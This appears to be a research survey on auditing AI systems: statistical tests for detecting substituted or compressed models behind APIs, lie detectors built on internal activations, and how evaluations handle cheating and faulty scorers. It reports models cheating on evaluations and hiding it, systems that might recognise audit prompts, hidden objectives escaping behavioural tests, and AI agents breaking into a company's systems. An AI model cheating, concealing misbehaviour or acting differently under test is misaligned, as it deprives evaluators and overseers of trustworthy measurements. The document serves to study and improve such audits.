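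An honest platform should produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the chance of more than 12 is below 5%, so a count above 12 is evidence of manipulation. The platform had to change 32% of the women's negative results to pass the fairness test. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% chance of detecting a change of that size when 127 of 750 queries are used for comparison. Their formula gives a chance close to 100% for the same inputs, so the 70% is only a rough guide. A more general formula for the share of manipulation that a single-source auditor would miss also has an error, because it gives a negative share for every possible acceptance rate.

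The auditor has to estimate the normal mismatch rate without the platform's help. If the auditor accepted a platform's claim that matching fails 20% of the time, the threshold would rise from 12 mismatches to about 33, which could hide a lot of manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend using outside sources, such as a census, to calibrate the comparison.

An auditor of a chatbot could send the same prompts through the developer's evaluation interface and through ordinary user accounts. Since replies vary between attempts, the auditor would do better to compare how often each source gives harmful replies than to look for exact matches. This could reveal that the developer had connected the two to different systems. It wouldn't reveal a system that recognises the test prompts, because such a system would behave equally well through both.

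### What more access, data and computing power buy

Access to a system's internals gives the auditor a different kind of evidence. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measure when such access helps more than additional queries or computing power. For each of three auditing tasks, they train neural networks to perform the audit, varying the network's size, the number of queries it gets and how much of the target's internal activity it sees. Combinations that perform equally well show how much of one resource can replace another.

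The first task is to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The error comes mainly from too little data, since the gap is defined by the classifier's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

The second task is to detect whether a developer has answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. With only the yes-or-no output, the auditor's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, no matter how many queries or how much computing power the auditor had. Access to the raw score behind the output raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The internal layer closest to the output added another 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05.

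The third task is to detect when a large language model's reply is a lie. The researchers took transcripts of four open models from Liars' Bench, an existing dataset in which the models are sometimes instructed to lie. They varied the number of labelled transcripts used to train the detector.

| Data available to the detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
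| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Giving the detector access to one layer raised its score more than giving it thirty times as many transcripts, and each further layer added at most 0.01 on average. The benefit also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, the detector scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so internal access could improve its score much more on Mistral. A rule that gave auditors a fixed level of access based on results from one model could be too strict or too lenient for another.

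These results cover only the methods that Goyal and colleagues tried, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The first two tasks used small simulated classifiers. The researchers also trained their detectors on correct labels, which a real auditor often lacks.

Access can also come with restrictions that reduce its value. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, with access that outsiders normally lack. But according to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could work on only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

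Internal access doesn't remove the need to measure sensitivity either. With all the internal layers and 3,000 transcripts, the lie detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. When models lied by changing their usual answer because the situation suggested a risk of harm, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training transcripts often slightly worsened performance on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the detectors learned features specific to the original kind. An auditor who uses internal evidence therefore has to calibrate the detector on each kind of lie that matters, as with a judge that reads only the replies.

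## Testing whether two systems are the same

A reading applies only to the system that produced it. If a company changes the model behind a chatbot after a regulator has certified it, the certified harm rate and the judge's calibration may no longer apply. Customers have a similar problem with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Many companies sell access to these models through a programming interface (API). They can cut costs by serving a smaller model, or by *quantising* the advertised one, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits. An auditor may therefore need to check that the model behind an API matches the one advertised or certified.

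Some deviations are accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that often stopped a model from choosing its most likely next words. The bug went undetected for weeks, and the model sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.

### Equal output distributions

Language models usually vary their replies to the same prompt, so the auditor has to compare distributions of replies. P(y | x) is the probability that the reference system gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) is the corresponding probability at the interface. The *null hypothesis* is that P and Q are equal for every prompt in the population that the auditor samples from. A test summarises both sets of replies in one number, the *statistic*, and rejects the null hypothesis if a number that large would rarely occur when the null hypothesis is true.

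The *false alarm rate* is how often the test rejects when the systems are equal, and auditors usually set it at 5%. *Power*, the test's sensitivity to a difference, is the probability of rejecting when the systems differ. It depends on the size and kind of difference, the prompts, the statistic and the number of queries. The meaning of "no difference detected" depends on the same factors.

### Comparing replies with one another

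Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only text from the two systems:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue, and collects an average of ten replies per prompt from each system.
2. A *kernel*, a function that measures similarity, compares replies to the same prompt in pairs. The preferred kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word).
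3. The auditor adds the average similarity between two reference replies to the average similarity between two interface replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference reply and an interface reply. The result is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD.
4. The auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times, recalculates the MMD each time, and rejects the null hypothesis if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

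Suppose the only possible replies are "yes" and "no", and the reference returns "yes" 50% of the time and the interface 60%. Two reference replies then match 50% of the time, two interface replies match 52% of the time, and a reference reply matches an interface reply 50% of the time. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. If the two distributions were equal, it would be zero, apart from sampling error.

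The kernel determines which differences the test can find. A kernel that checks only whether answers are correct cannot separate two systems that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. A kernel that counts only identical replies can detect any difference in principle, but in a small sample of long replies there may be no identical pairs. The position-by-position kernel works better in small samples, but it misses differences that appear only in how letters are combined across positions. If one system answers AA or BB equally often and another answers AB or BA equally often, each letter is equally common at each position in both systems, so the MMD is zero.

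In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The verdict sometimes depended on the prompts. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B failed on programming tasks but passed on Wikipedia text and general instructions. Amazon's Llama 3 8B failed only on the general instructions. An auditor who had used only Wikipedia text would have passed both. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that the company did not see the results before publication.)

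### Where text-only tests had little power

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the MMD test to models compressed to 8 bits. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, even when the compressed model answered every request. Since the false alarm rate was also 5%, the test was hardly better than raising alarms at random. The test did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but only when the compressed version answered most requests. When that version answered 20% of them, power was again about 5%. The 77.4% median also covers watermarks and 4-bit compression, which may partly explain why it is so much higher.

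Other text-based checks did no better on compressed models. Classifiers trained to distinguish the writing of original and compressed models were right between 48% and 52% of the time. On the MMLU exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed version scored 77.8%. Asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and a provider can change the answer with a hidden instruction.

### Ranking each reply against the reference

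In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the API only once. To run their test, the auditor needs a copy of the reference model that outputs its probabilities for each token.

1. The auditor sends 100 ordinary user questions to the interface and collects one reply to each. The local copy answers each question 100 times.
2. Each reply gets a score for how unexpected it is. For every token, the auditor finds its place in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm, and averages over the reply.
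3. The auditor works out what share of the 100 reference replies score lower than the interface's reply, breaking ties at random.
4. If the two systems are the same, these 100 shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test, Cramér–von Mises, measures how uneven they are.

For example, if a compressed model chooses unlikely words slightly too often, too many of the shares will be close to 1. Because the test pools all the prompts, deviations in opposite directions can cancel. If a system's shares were all below 0.5 on half the prompts and all above 0.5 on the other half, the pooled shares could still look perfectly even.

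The table compares the power of this test with that of the MMD test when each makes 100 calls to the interface. Power is averaged over all shares of requests the provider might divert to the compressed model, from none to all. For an undetectable change, it would be about 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
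| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test is better than MMD at detecting 4-bit compression, but neither test reliably detects 8-bit compression. Both are good at detecting a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, with the rank test scoring 0.86 to 0.90 and MMD 0.75 to 0.82. The rank test's larger practical advantage may be that it uses ordinary questions and never repeats one, so a provider would find it harder to recognise the audit and answer with the correct model. But it works only for open-weight models, or for a certified model that the regulator can run itself.

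### Betting that a chosen behaviour has changed

A regulator may accept changes in a chatbot's wording, provided the chatbot does not become more harmful. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) tests one chosen behaviour and allows it to change by up to a set amount, the *tolerance* ε. The auditor sends each prompt to both the certified model and the current one, and a judge scores each reply between 0 and 1 for the chosen behaviour, such as toxicity.

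The test treats evidence as winnings from a series of bets that the models differ. It starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from past scores which values are typical of each model. For a new pair of scores, b from the certified model and b′ from the current one, the test multiplies its wealth by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

The auditor reports a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the true difference is within the tolerance, φ(b) exceeds φ(b′) by at most ε on average, so the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. A bettor who cannot expect to gain has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting wealth, so the false alarm rate is at most 5% however often the auditor checks. An ordinary test would produce far more false alarms if the auditor checked after every prompt and stopped at the first significant result. If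 the models differ and wealth grows by 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in stages. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, the test gave a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs.

They measured distance as the largest average gap that an allowed φ can produce between the two sets of scores. To set a strict tolerance, they measured the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, and got 0.0038. For a yes-or-no behaviour, this distance is slightly smaller than the difference in flagged rates, so a tolerance of 0.01 permits a change of just over one percentage point.

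The same judge evaluates both models, as in a forward comparison, but its errors still reduce any change in the flagged rate to J times the change in true harm. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, such as after a trigger.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is called *dilution*. If a share λ goes to a substitute with output distribution R, users receive replies from the mixture

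Q = (1 − λ)P + λR, so Q − P = λ(R − P)

Every difference between the interface and the reference is λ times what it would be under full substitution. Take the earlier yes-or-no example with λ = 0.1. The interface now says yes 51% of the time instead of 60%, and the gap from the reference falls from 10 points to 1. (The MMD is a squared distance, so it falls by a factor of 100, from 0.02 to 0.0002.)

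The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of queries, so an auditor needs about 100 times as many queries to detect an average difference one tenth as large. In general, the required number of queries grows as 1/λ².

The cost rises more slowly if the substitute sometimes gives a reply that the advertised model almost never gives. Call such a reply a *tell*, and let q be the share of the substitute's replies that are tells. The chance of seeing none in n queries is (1 − λq)^n, so to keep the chance of missing the dilution below δ, the auditor needs about

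n = ln(1/δ) / (λq)

The number of queries needed grows as 1/λ, so at λ = 0.1 the auditor needs only 10 times as many as for full substitution. With q = 0.5 and δ = 5%, the auditor needs 6 queries for full substitution, 60 at λ = 0.1 and 600 at λ = 0.01.

The advantage disappears if the advertised model also produces tells. If it does so 5% of the time, the auditor has to detect a rise from 5% to 9.5% at λ = 0.1. This takes about 350 queries for the same 5% risk of a miss and a 5% false alarm rate. At λ = 0.01 the rate rises only to 5.45%, and the auditor needs about 26,000 queries.

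*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) derives both growth rates and shows that when a substitute is similar enough to the advertised model, every test needs a number of queries that grows as 1/λ². The paper's audit, IRIS, asks the interface for short random numbers or strings, because language models are poor at randomness and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained on labelled replies estimates how likely each reply is to come from the advertised model, and IRIS counts the least likely ones as signs of a substitute.

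The auditor can also estimate λ from the share of replies that are tells, using the Rogan–Gladen estimator with q as the sensitivity and the advertised model's tell rate as the false alarm rate. For example, with 15 tells in 80 replies, a 5% tell rate for the advertised model and a q of 50%, the estimate is 31%. If the auditor doesn't know which substitute the provider uses, setting q to 1 gives a lower bound, which is 14% in this example.

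To test the audit, Zhang and colleagues mixed real replies from 17 models in known proportions and used 80 queries per audit. The table covers 218 of the 272 pairs, those in which the advertised model and the substitute had tell rates at least 15 percentage points apart.

| Share diverted | Average power | Pairs with power of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 31% |
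| 30% | 85% | 64% |
| 50% | 96% | 87% |

At λ = 0, the audit raised an alarm 2% of the time. The results look good for large diversions between distinct models, but the other 54 pairs included close relatives, such as different sizes of Qwen3, which are natural choices for a cheaper substitute. The audit reached 95% power at a 30% diversion for only about half of all 272 pairs. Its power at a 20% diversion is much higher than the 5% that Cai and colleagues found for the MMD test, but they were trying to detect a compressed version of the same model, which is harder.

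This version of IRIS allows the advertised model a fixed tell rate, so the number of queries it needs grows as 1/λ². In a separate analysis of how many queries it takes for a diluted batch to score higher than an undiluted one 95% of the time, the typical pair needed about 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries at diversions of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, which fits 1/λ. An auditor with one suspect interface also needs a threshold with a known false alarm rate.

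An audit that raises an alarm at the first tell needs a lot of reference data. Its overall false alarm rate over 60 queries stays within 5% only if the advertised model produces a tell in less than about 0.08% of replies. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 3,600 reference replies with no tells to establish this.

With less data, the false alarm rate can be far off for individual models. It averaged 1.7% over the 218 pairs but reached 56% for the worst one. A more cautious test reduced the worst case to 39%, but it also lowered average power at a 30% diversion from 85% to 78%. A provider accused on this evidence could reasonably ask for its own model's false alarm rate instead of the average.

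### Ordinary variation between servers

An honest provider may fail a test that requires identical replies. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. A tiny difference can change one token, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and produced 80 different replies. Cai and colleagues also chose the most likely token each time when they compared commercial services with local copies, and none of the replies to 100 questions matched exactly.

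Sensitive tests detect such variation. Zhu and colleagues ran three models on two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the A6000. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the rank test raised an alarm in 6–9% of trials and the MMD test in 8–14%. Formatting can have an even larger effect. One provider's replies lacked the space at the start, which shifted every character by one position, and the MMD test flagged that provider in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

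IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in number precision and software. The alarms are therefore correct that the distributions differ, but they do not show that any provider swapped the model.

The auditor therefore needs to measure the reference repeatedly on every chip and software setup that would be acceptable at the interface. Karvonen and colleagues pool the results from such setups and flag only what falls outside the pooled range. Gao and colleagues ran Llama at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged an endpoint only if it differed significantly from both versions.

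Accepting a wider range of variation makes small changes harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues' method replays the interface's replies on a trusted copy and measures how far each token is from the one the copy would have chosen. It detects 4-bit compression from 300 tokens. For one Qwen3 model, the method distinguished a slightly higher temperature setting from ordinary variation well when the chips matched, but less well when the researchers accepted two types of chip. The provider and the auditor must also use the same random seed, unless the auditor requests the most likely token every time.

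A confirmed difference may not matter to users. On programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD between two endpoints and the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). An auditor who finds a difference should then probe the behaviour that matters, such as how often the system gives harmful replies.

### Showing that two systems are close enough

An equality test will reject almost any pair of real servers if it uses enough queries, and will fail to detect a substitute if it uses too few. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) instead use an *equivalence test*, whose null hypothesis is that the systems differ by at least a margin θ. Rejecting it is evidence that they differ by less than θ. The null hypothesis in Richter and colleagues' test is that the difference is within the tolerance, so a run without an alarm does not show that the certified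 behaviour is intact.

A simple equivalence test for a difference in rates checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin, which gives a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests on each of two chatbots, with 5% of replies flagged from both, the interval for the difference in readings extends 1.6 points either side of zero. Dividing by the J of 0.29 for both chatbots gives 5.5 points either side for the difference in true rates. The regulator could conclude that the harm rates are within 6 points of each other but not that they are within 2. It would need about 24,000 tests of each chatbot for an 80% chance of showing that two equal rates are within 2 points of each other.

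Liu and Gandy extend the idea to whole distributions, with the margin expressed as a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One version of their test declares equivalence too often when the margin or the sample is small, while a more reliable version has less power. They suggest using the smallest margin that gives the test a chosen power. The margin then depends on the available data, but a regulator would need to first decide how large a change in behaviour it could accept, then work out how many queries that takes.

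## How audits and published evaluations treat their probes

Someone has to decide what counts as a pass before an auditor can correct a reading or compare it with another. In two evaluations published in 2026, that decision affected the results more than sampling error did.

### Three scores from one set of runs

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carries out software tasks (METR, 2026). METR used over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths to find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its *50% time horizon*. The method resembles item response theory, but uses the time a person needs in place of an estimated difficulty.

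GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How a detected cheat counts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
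| Not at all, because METR drops the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of the same length. It cheats in 40 attempts, and in the other 60 it succeeds 30 times and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 30% if the auditor counts the cheating attempts as failures, 50% (30 out of 60) if the auditor drops them, and 70% if the auditor counts them as successes.

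The 30% is the rate at which the model solves tasks within the rules when it has the chance to cheat. It may underestimate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, because the model may have taken shortcuts on tasks it could have solved. The 70% is the rate at which the model passes by any means. That rate could interest someone who worries about hacking. But it makes no sense on METR's time scale, which is based on how long a person needs to do the task properly, because a model that finds the answer to a 16-hour task in a hidden file has not done 16 hours' worth of programming.

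The 50% figure rests on the assumption that the model would have solved the tasks it cheated on as often as it solved the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 50% is too high. Dropping runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

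The model's success rate without cheating would be between 30%, if it failed all 40 of those tasks, and 70%, if it solved them all. The auditor could narrow this range by closing the loopholes and repeating the 40 attempts, but not by doing more runs of the same kind.

Even that range assumes that the auditor detects every cheat. If the model cheated 50 times and the auditor caught 40, the ten it missed are among the 30 successes counted as honest. The strictest rule then gives 30% when the honest rate is 20%. Missed cheats therefore raise METR's 11.3-hour figure, and honest successes flagged as cheating lower it. METR doesn't report how often its detection makes either error.

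Other evaluators' experience suggests that missed cheats are a serious possibility. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. The US standards institute, NIST, had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave language models a list of known cheats for each test, with examples, and had them search for matches. Language models used this way are also judges, so their sensitivity needs measuring too.

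METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. All of them depend heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, and it thinks the prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. The largest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. To judge the model's capabilities, METR instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a sensible way to handle a failed measurement, but the conclusion then depends partly on OpenAI's figures.

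METR also found the misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of cheating and concealment, which suggested that it would catch more worrying tendencies too. METR is using overt misbehaviour as a positive control for hidden misbehaviour, but monitoring can be much more sensitive to obvious cases than to concealed ones. METR partly recognises this, saying it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less visibly, since they might have learned to evade detection.

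### A scorer that rejects correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads each report and writes a fix, and hidden automated tests check whether the fix works. For this benchmark, sensitivity is the probability that a correct fix passes.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that o3, an older model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

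At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function with a name that the problem description did not mention, so many correct fixes failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that the description did not specify. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

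The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If their tests rejected every correct fix and all the other tests were accurate, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, so faulty tests could account for up to 82 of those failures.

Dividing a model's score by 0.836 would not correct it, though, because a model can pass a faulty test if it learned the test's requirements in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which adds 6.2 points to its score. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not, and referred to the software version that had introduced it. A model trained on the original fixes can therefore outscore one that programs equally well but was not trained on them. The same problem arises with a judge whose sensitivity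 differs between systems.

OpenAI checked how widely models had seen the problems by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some problems. Word-for-word reproduction is hard to explain by chance, so this is good evidence of exposure. It doesn't show what share of the problems each model had seen, because OpenAI didn't measure how often its questioning misses exposure. The closest comparison to a clean control was SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which the same procedure found fewer and milder cases.

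### Why the 138 problems cannot stand for the rest

The 59.4% cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. It would give 297 faulty problems and limit a perfect programmer to about 41%, but models scored almost twice that. The figure is too high for the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often got wrong, and a test that rejects correct fixes is one reason for getting a problem wrong. Such tests are therefore much more common among the 138 chosen problems than among the 362 that o3 solved consistently. Some of the 362 may still have them, since o3 could have remembered or guessed the required details.

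Selecting failures for review also hides the opposite fault, tests that are too lenient. These tests accept incorrect fixes, so models tend to pass them, and most of the affected problems would be among the 362 that nobody reviewed. The audit therefore gives evidence about the benchmark's sensitivity but very little about its specificity. Researchers who study medical tests call this problem *verification bias*. It occurs when doctors order a definitive examination only for patients with one test result, and so cannot work out both error rates.

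Reviewing a random sample of the other problems would fill much of the gap. If engineers reviewed 60 of the 362 and found no faults of either kind, the rule of three would put the upper limit on faults at about 5% of the 362, or 18 problems. But reviewers also miss faults. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones, and at least 82 of the 500 they kept turned out to be faulty.

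### What a report should contain

Kaur, whose paper supplied the likelihood ratio for a clean run, also proposes a 22-field reporting template, which the evaluator fills in once for each type of harm and each model. The table shows the template's main fields filled in for a hypothetical audit in which the regulator tests a chatbot and finds no harm. Experts check every flag, so there are no false alarms.

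| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trial unit | One conversation, unrelated to the others |
| Counts | 0 harmful conversations in 1,000 |
| Positive control | A chatbot trained to do harm; the probe caught 30 of 100 known cases |
| q1, chance of a finding per trial if the system is unsafe | 0.3% (harm in 1% of uses × sensitivity of 0.3) |
| q0, the same chance if the system is acceptable | 0.15% (harm in 0.5% of uses × sensitivity of 0.3) |
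| Smallest harm rate found at least once with 80% probability | 0.54% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.22 |
| Claim licensed | Harm rate below 1.4% in uses like those tested |

The claim uses 21%, the lower end of the interval for sensitivity. At that value, the likelihood ratio would be 0.35, so the evidence would be noticeably weaker. Kaur's template has a field for the name of the positive control but none for the number of control cases, which a reader needs to calculate the interval. It also has no field for runs that the evaluator dropped or reclassified, though METR's post shows why one is needed.

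The last row of the table is the most useful, because it replaces "we observed no harmful outputs" with a claim that readers can check. When a harm is too rare to test at any feasible scale, Kaur recommends saying so and naming the other evidence the developer relies on.

Few developers seem to publish even the counts behind their harm rates. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described how far the results depended on one another. Kaur has left the details for a separate paper, so these numbers are provisional.

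Without the counts, readers cannot tell how precise a percentage is. A harm rate of 0.4% could mean 2 harmful replies in 500, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 1.4%, or 200 in 50,000, with an interval from 0.35% to 0.46%. A developer already has the counts when it calculates the percentage. Measuring q1 takes more work, but Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models and almost never report how often their tests catch them.

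### What official guidance requires

The most detailed official advice on these points is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network's ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. The Network recommends that evaluators use human labels on a representative sample to check both automated judges and programs that search transcripts for cheating. It also recommends reporting uncertainty, choosing the number of test items with a power calculation, and considering prediction-powered inference.

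These recommendations cover much of what an auditor needs to calibrate a judge. But the Network sets no minimum sensitivity, and its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators get no advice on how a judge's error rates should change their conclusions. The guidance also excludes attempts to break a system's safeguards and tests of how a system tends to behave, which make up most of the audits that need to correct for a judge's errors.

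Some of the advice makes results less precise. The Network suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of a benchmark's items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final result, so that evaluators don't tune their procedure to the items they report. With a 500-item benchmark, this leaves 100 to 150 items for the final result and widens the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% from about 4 points to between 8 and 10. The Network notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage, so larger benchmarks can reserve a larger share for the final result.

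It also advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, which may reveal that a provider is serving a degraded model. But an auditor who looks for errors only when the results disagree with the developer's will miss errors that bring the two into agreement.

NIST's guidance was still at an early stage in 2026, when *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose calculating uncertainty with generalised linear mixed models, which can separate differences between questions from other variation. NIST illustrates the approach with 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that it often estimates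 uncertainty more precisely than current methods. A mixed model analyses the scores it receives, so it would not by itself correct for tests that reject right answers.

In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice. According to the Network, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A scorer like the one in SWE-bench Verified would threaten internal validity, and unrealistic test conversations would threaten external validity. But the requirement is so general that two evaluators could both claim to meet it with judges of very different sensitivity.

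### What an assurance level says about a probe

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. As the level rises, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and move from mostly assessing a particular system to examining the whole organisation.

The levels mainly describe access and independence, neither of which determines whether a judge catches 90% of harmful replies or 20%. But each level affects what an auditor can find out about a probe:

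- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers. An auditor can already measure a judge's errors at this level, because that takes only outputs and human labels. It is harder to check whether the test conversations resemble real use.
- AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more non-public information. If this included a random sample of real conversations, auditors could estimate how severe real cases are and how often the tests fail to bring them out.
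- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors should be able to rule out significant deception by the company, so they would need methods with a known and very high sensitivity to systems designed to pass the audit.

Auditors should therefore report both an assurance level and the probe's measured sensitivity. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A judge's error rates would be a natural condition to include.

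### Claims that outputs may not support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that better behavioural tests will not be enough. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and compared the access each one assumes with the access outside evaluators usually have, calling the difference the *audit gap*. By their coding, which involves judgement, each of the seven cases they examine most closely has this gap for at least one of its claims.

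They accept behavioural evidence for limits on bias and for showing that a capability is present, but not for ruling out a hidden objective or deception. Their main reason, similar to the argument about hidden triggers, is that a system that conceals an objective during testing can leave the same record as one that never had it.

Tests can still provide some evidence about hidden objectives. If a probe finds some planted objectives, a clean result is at least slightly more likely from a system without a hidden objective than from a system with one. That evidence is often too weak to support a claim with severe consequences, which is the only kind that Seth and Sankarapu want to restrict. Their other category may also be too generous. METR's case shows that passing a test does not establish a capability if the model could have cheated, and SWE-bench Verified shows that failing one does not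 establish that the capability is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as classifiers trained on its internal activations. In one study they cite, such classifiers caught 95–99% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. These results look far better than most judges', but they come from test scenarios with known labels. Goyal and colleagues' tests of lie detectors show that an internal detector can do almost perfectly on one kind of lie and little better than chance on another. Seth and Sankarapu say that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

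### The costs of saying more

The main argument against fuller reporting is that developers can tune their systems to a published test. SWE-bench Verified shows this can happen without intent to cheat, because its problems and solutions were public and many developers train on public code. OpenAI recommends protecting published datasets with passwords and filtering them out of training data, and it plans to invest in privately written tests. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

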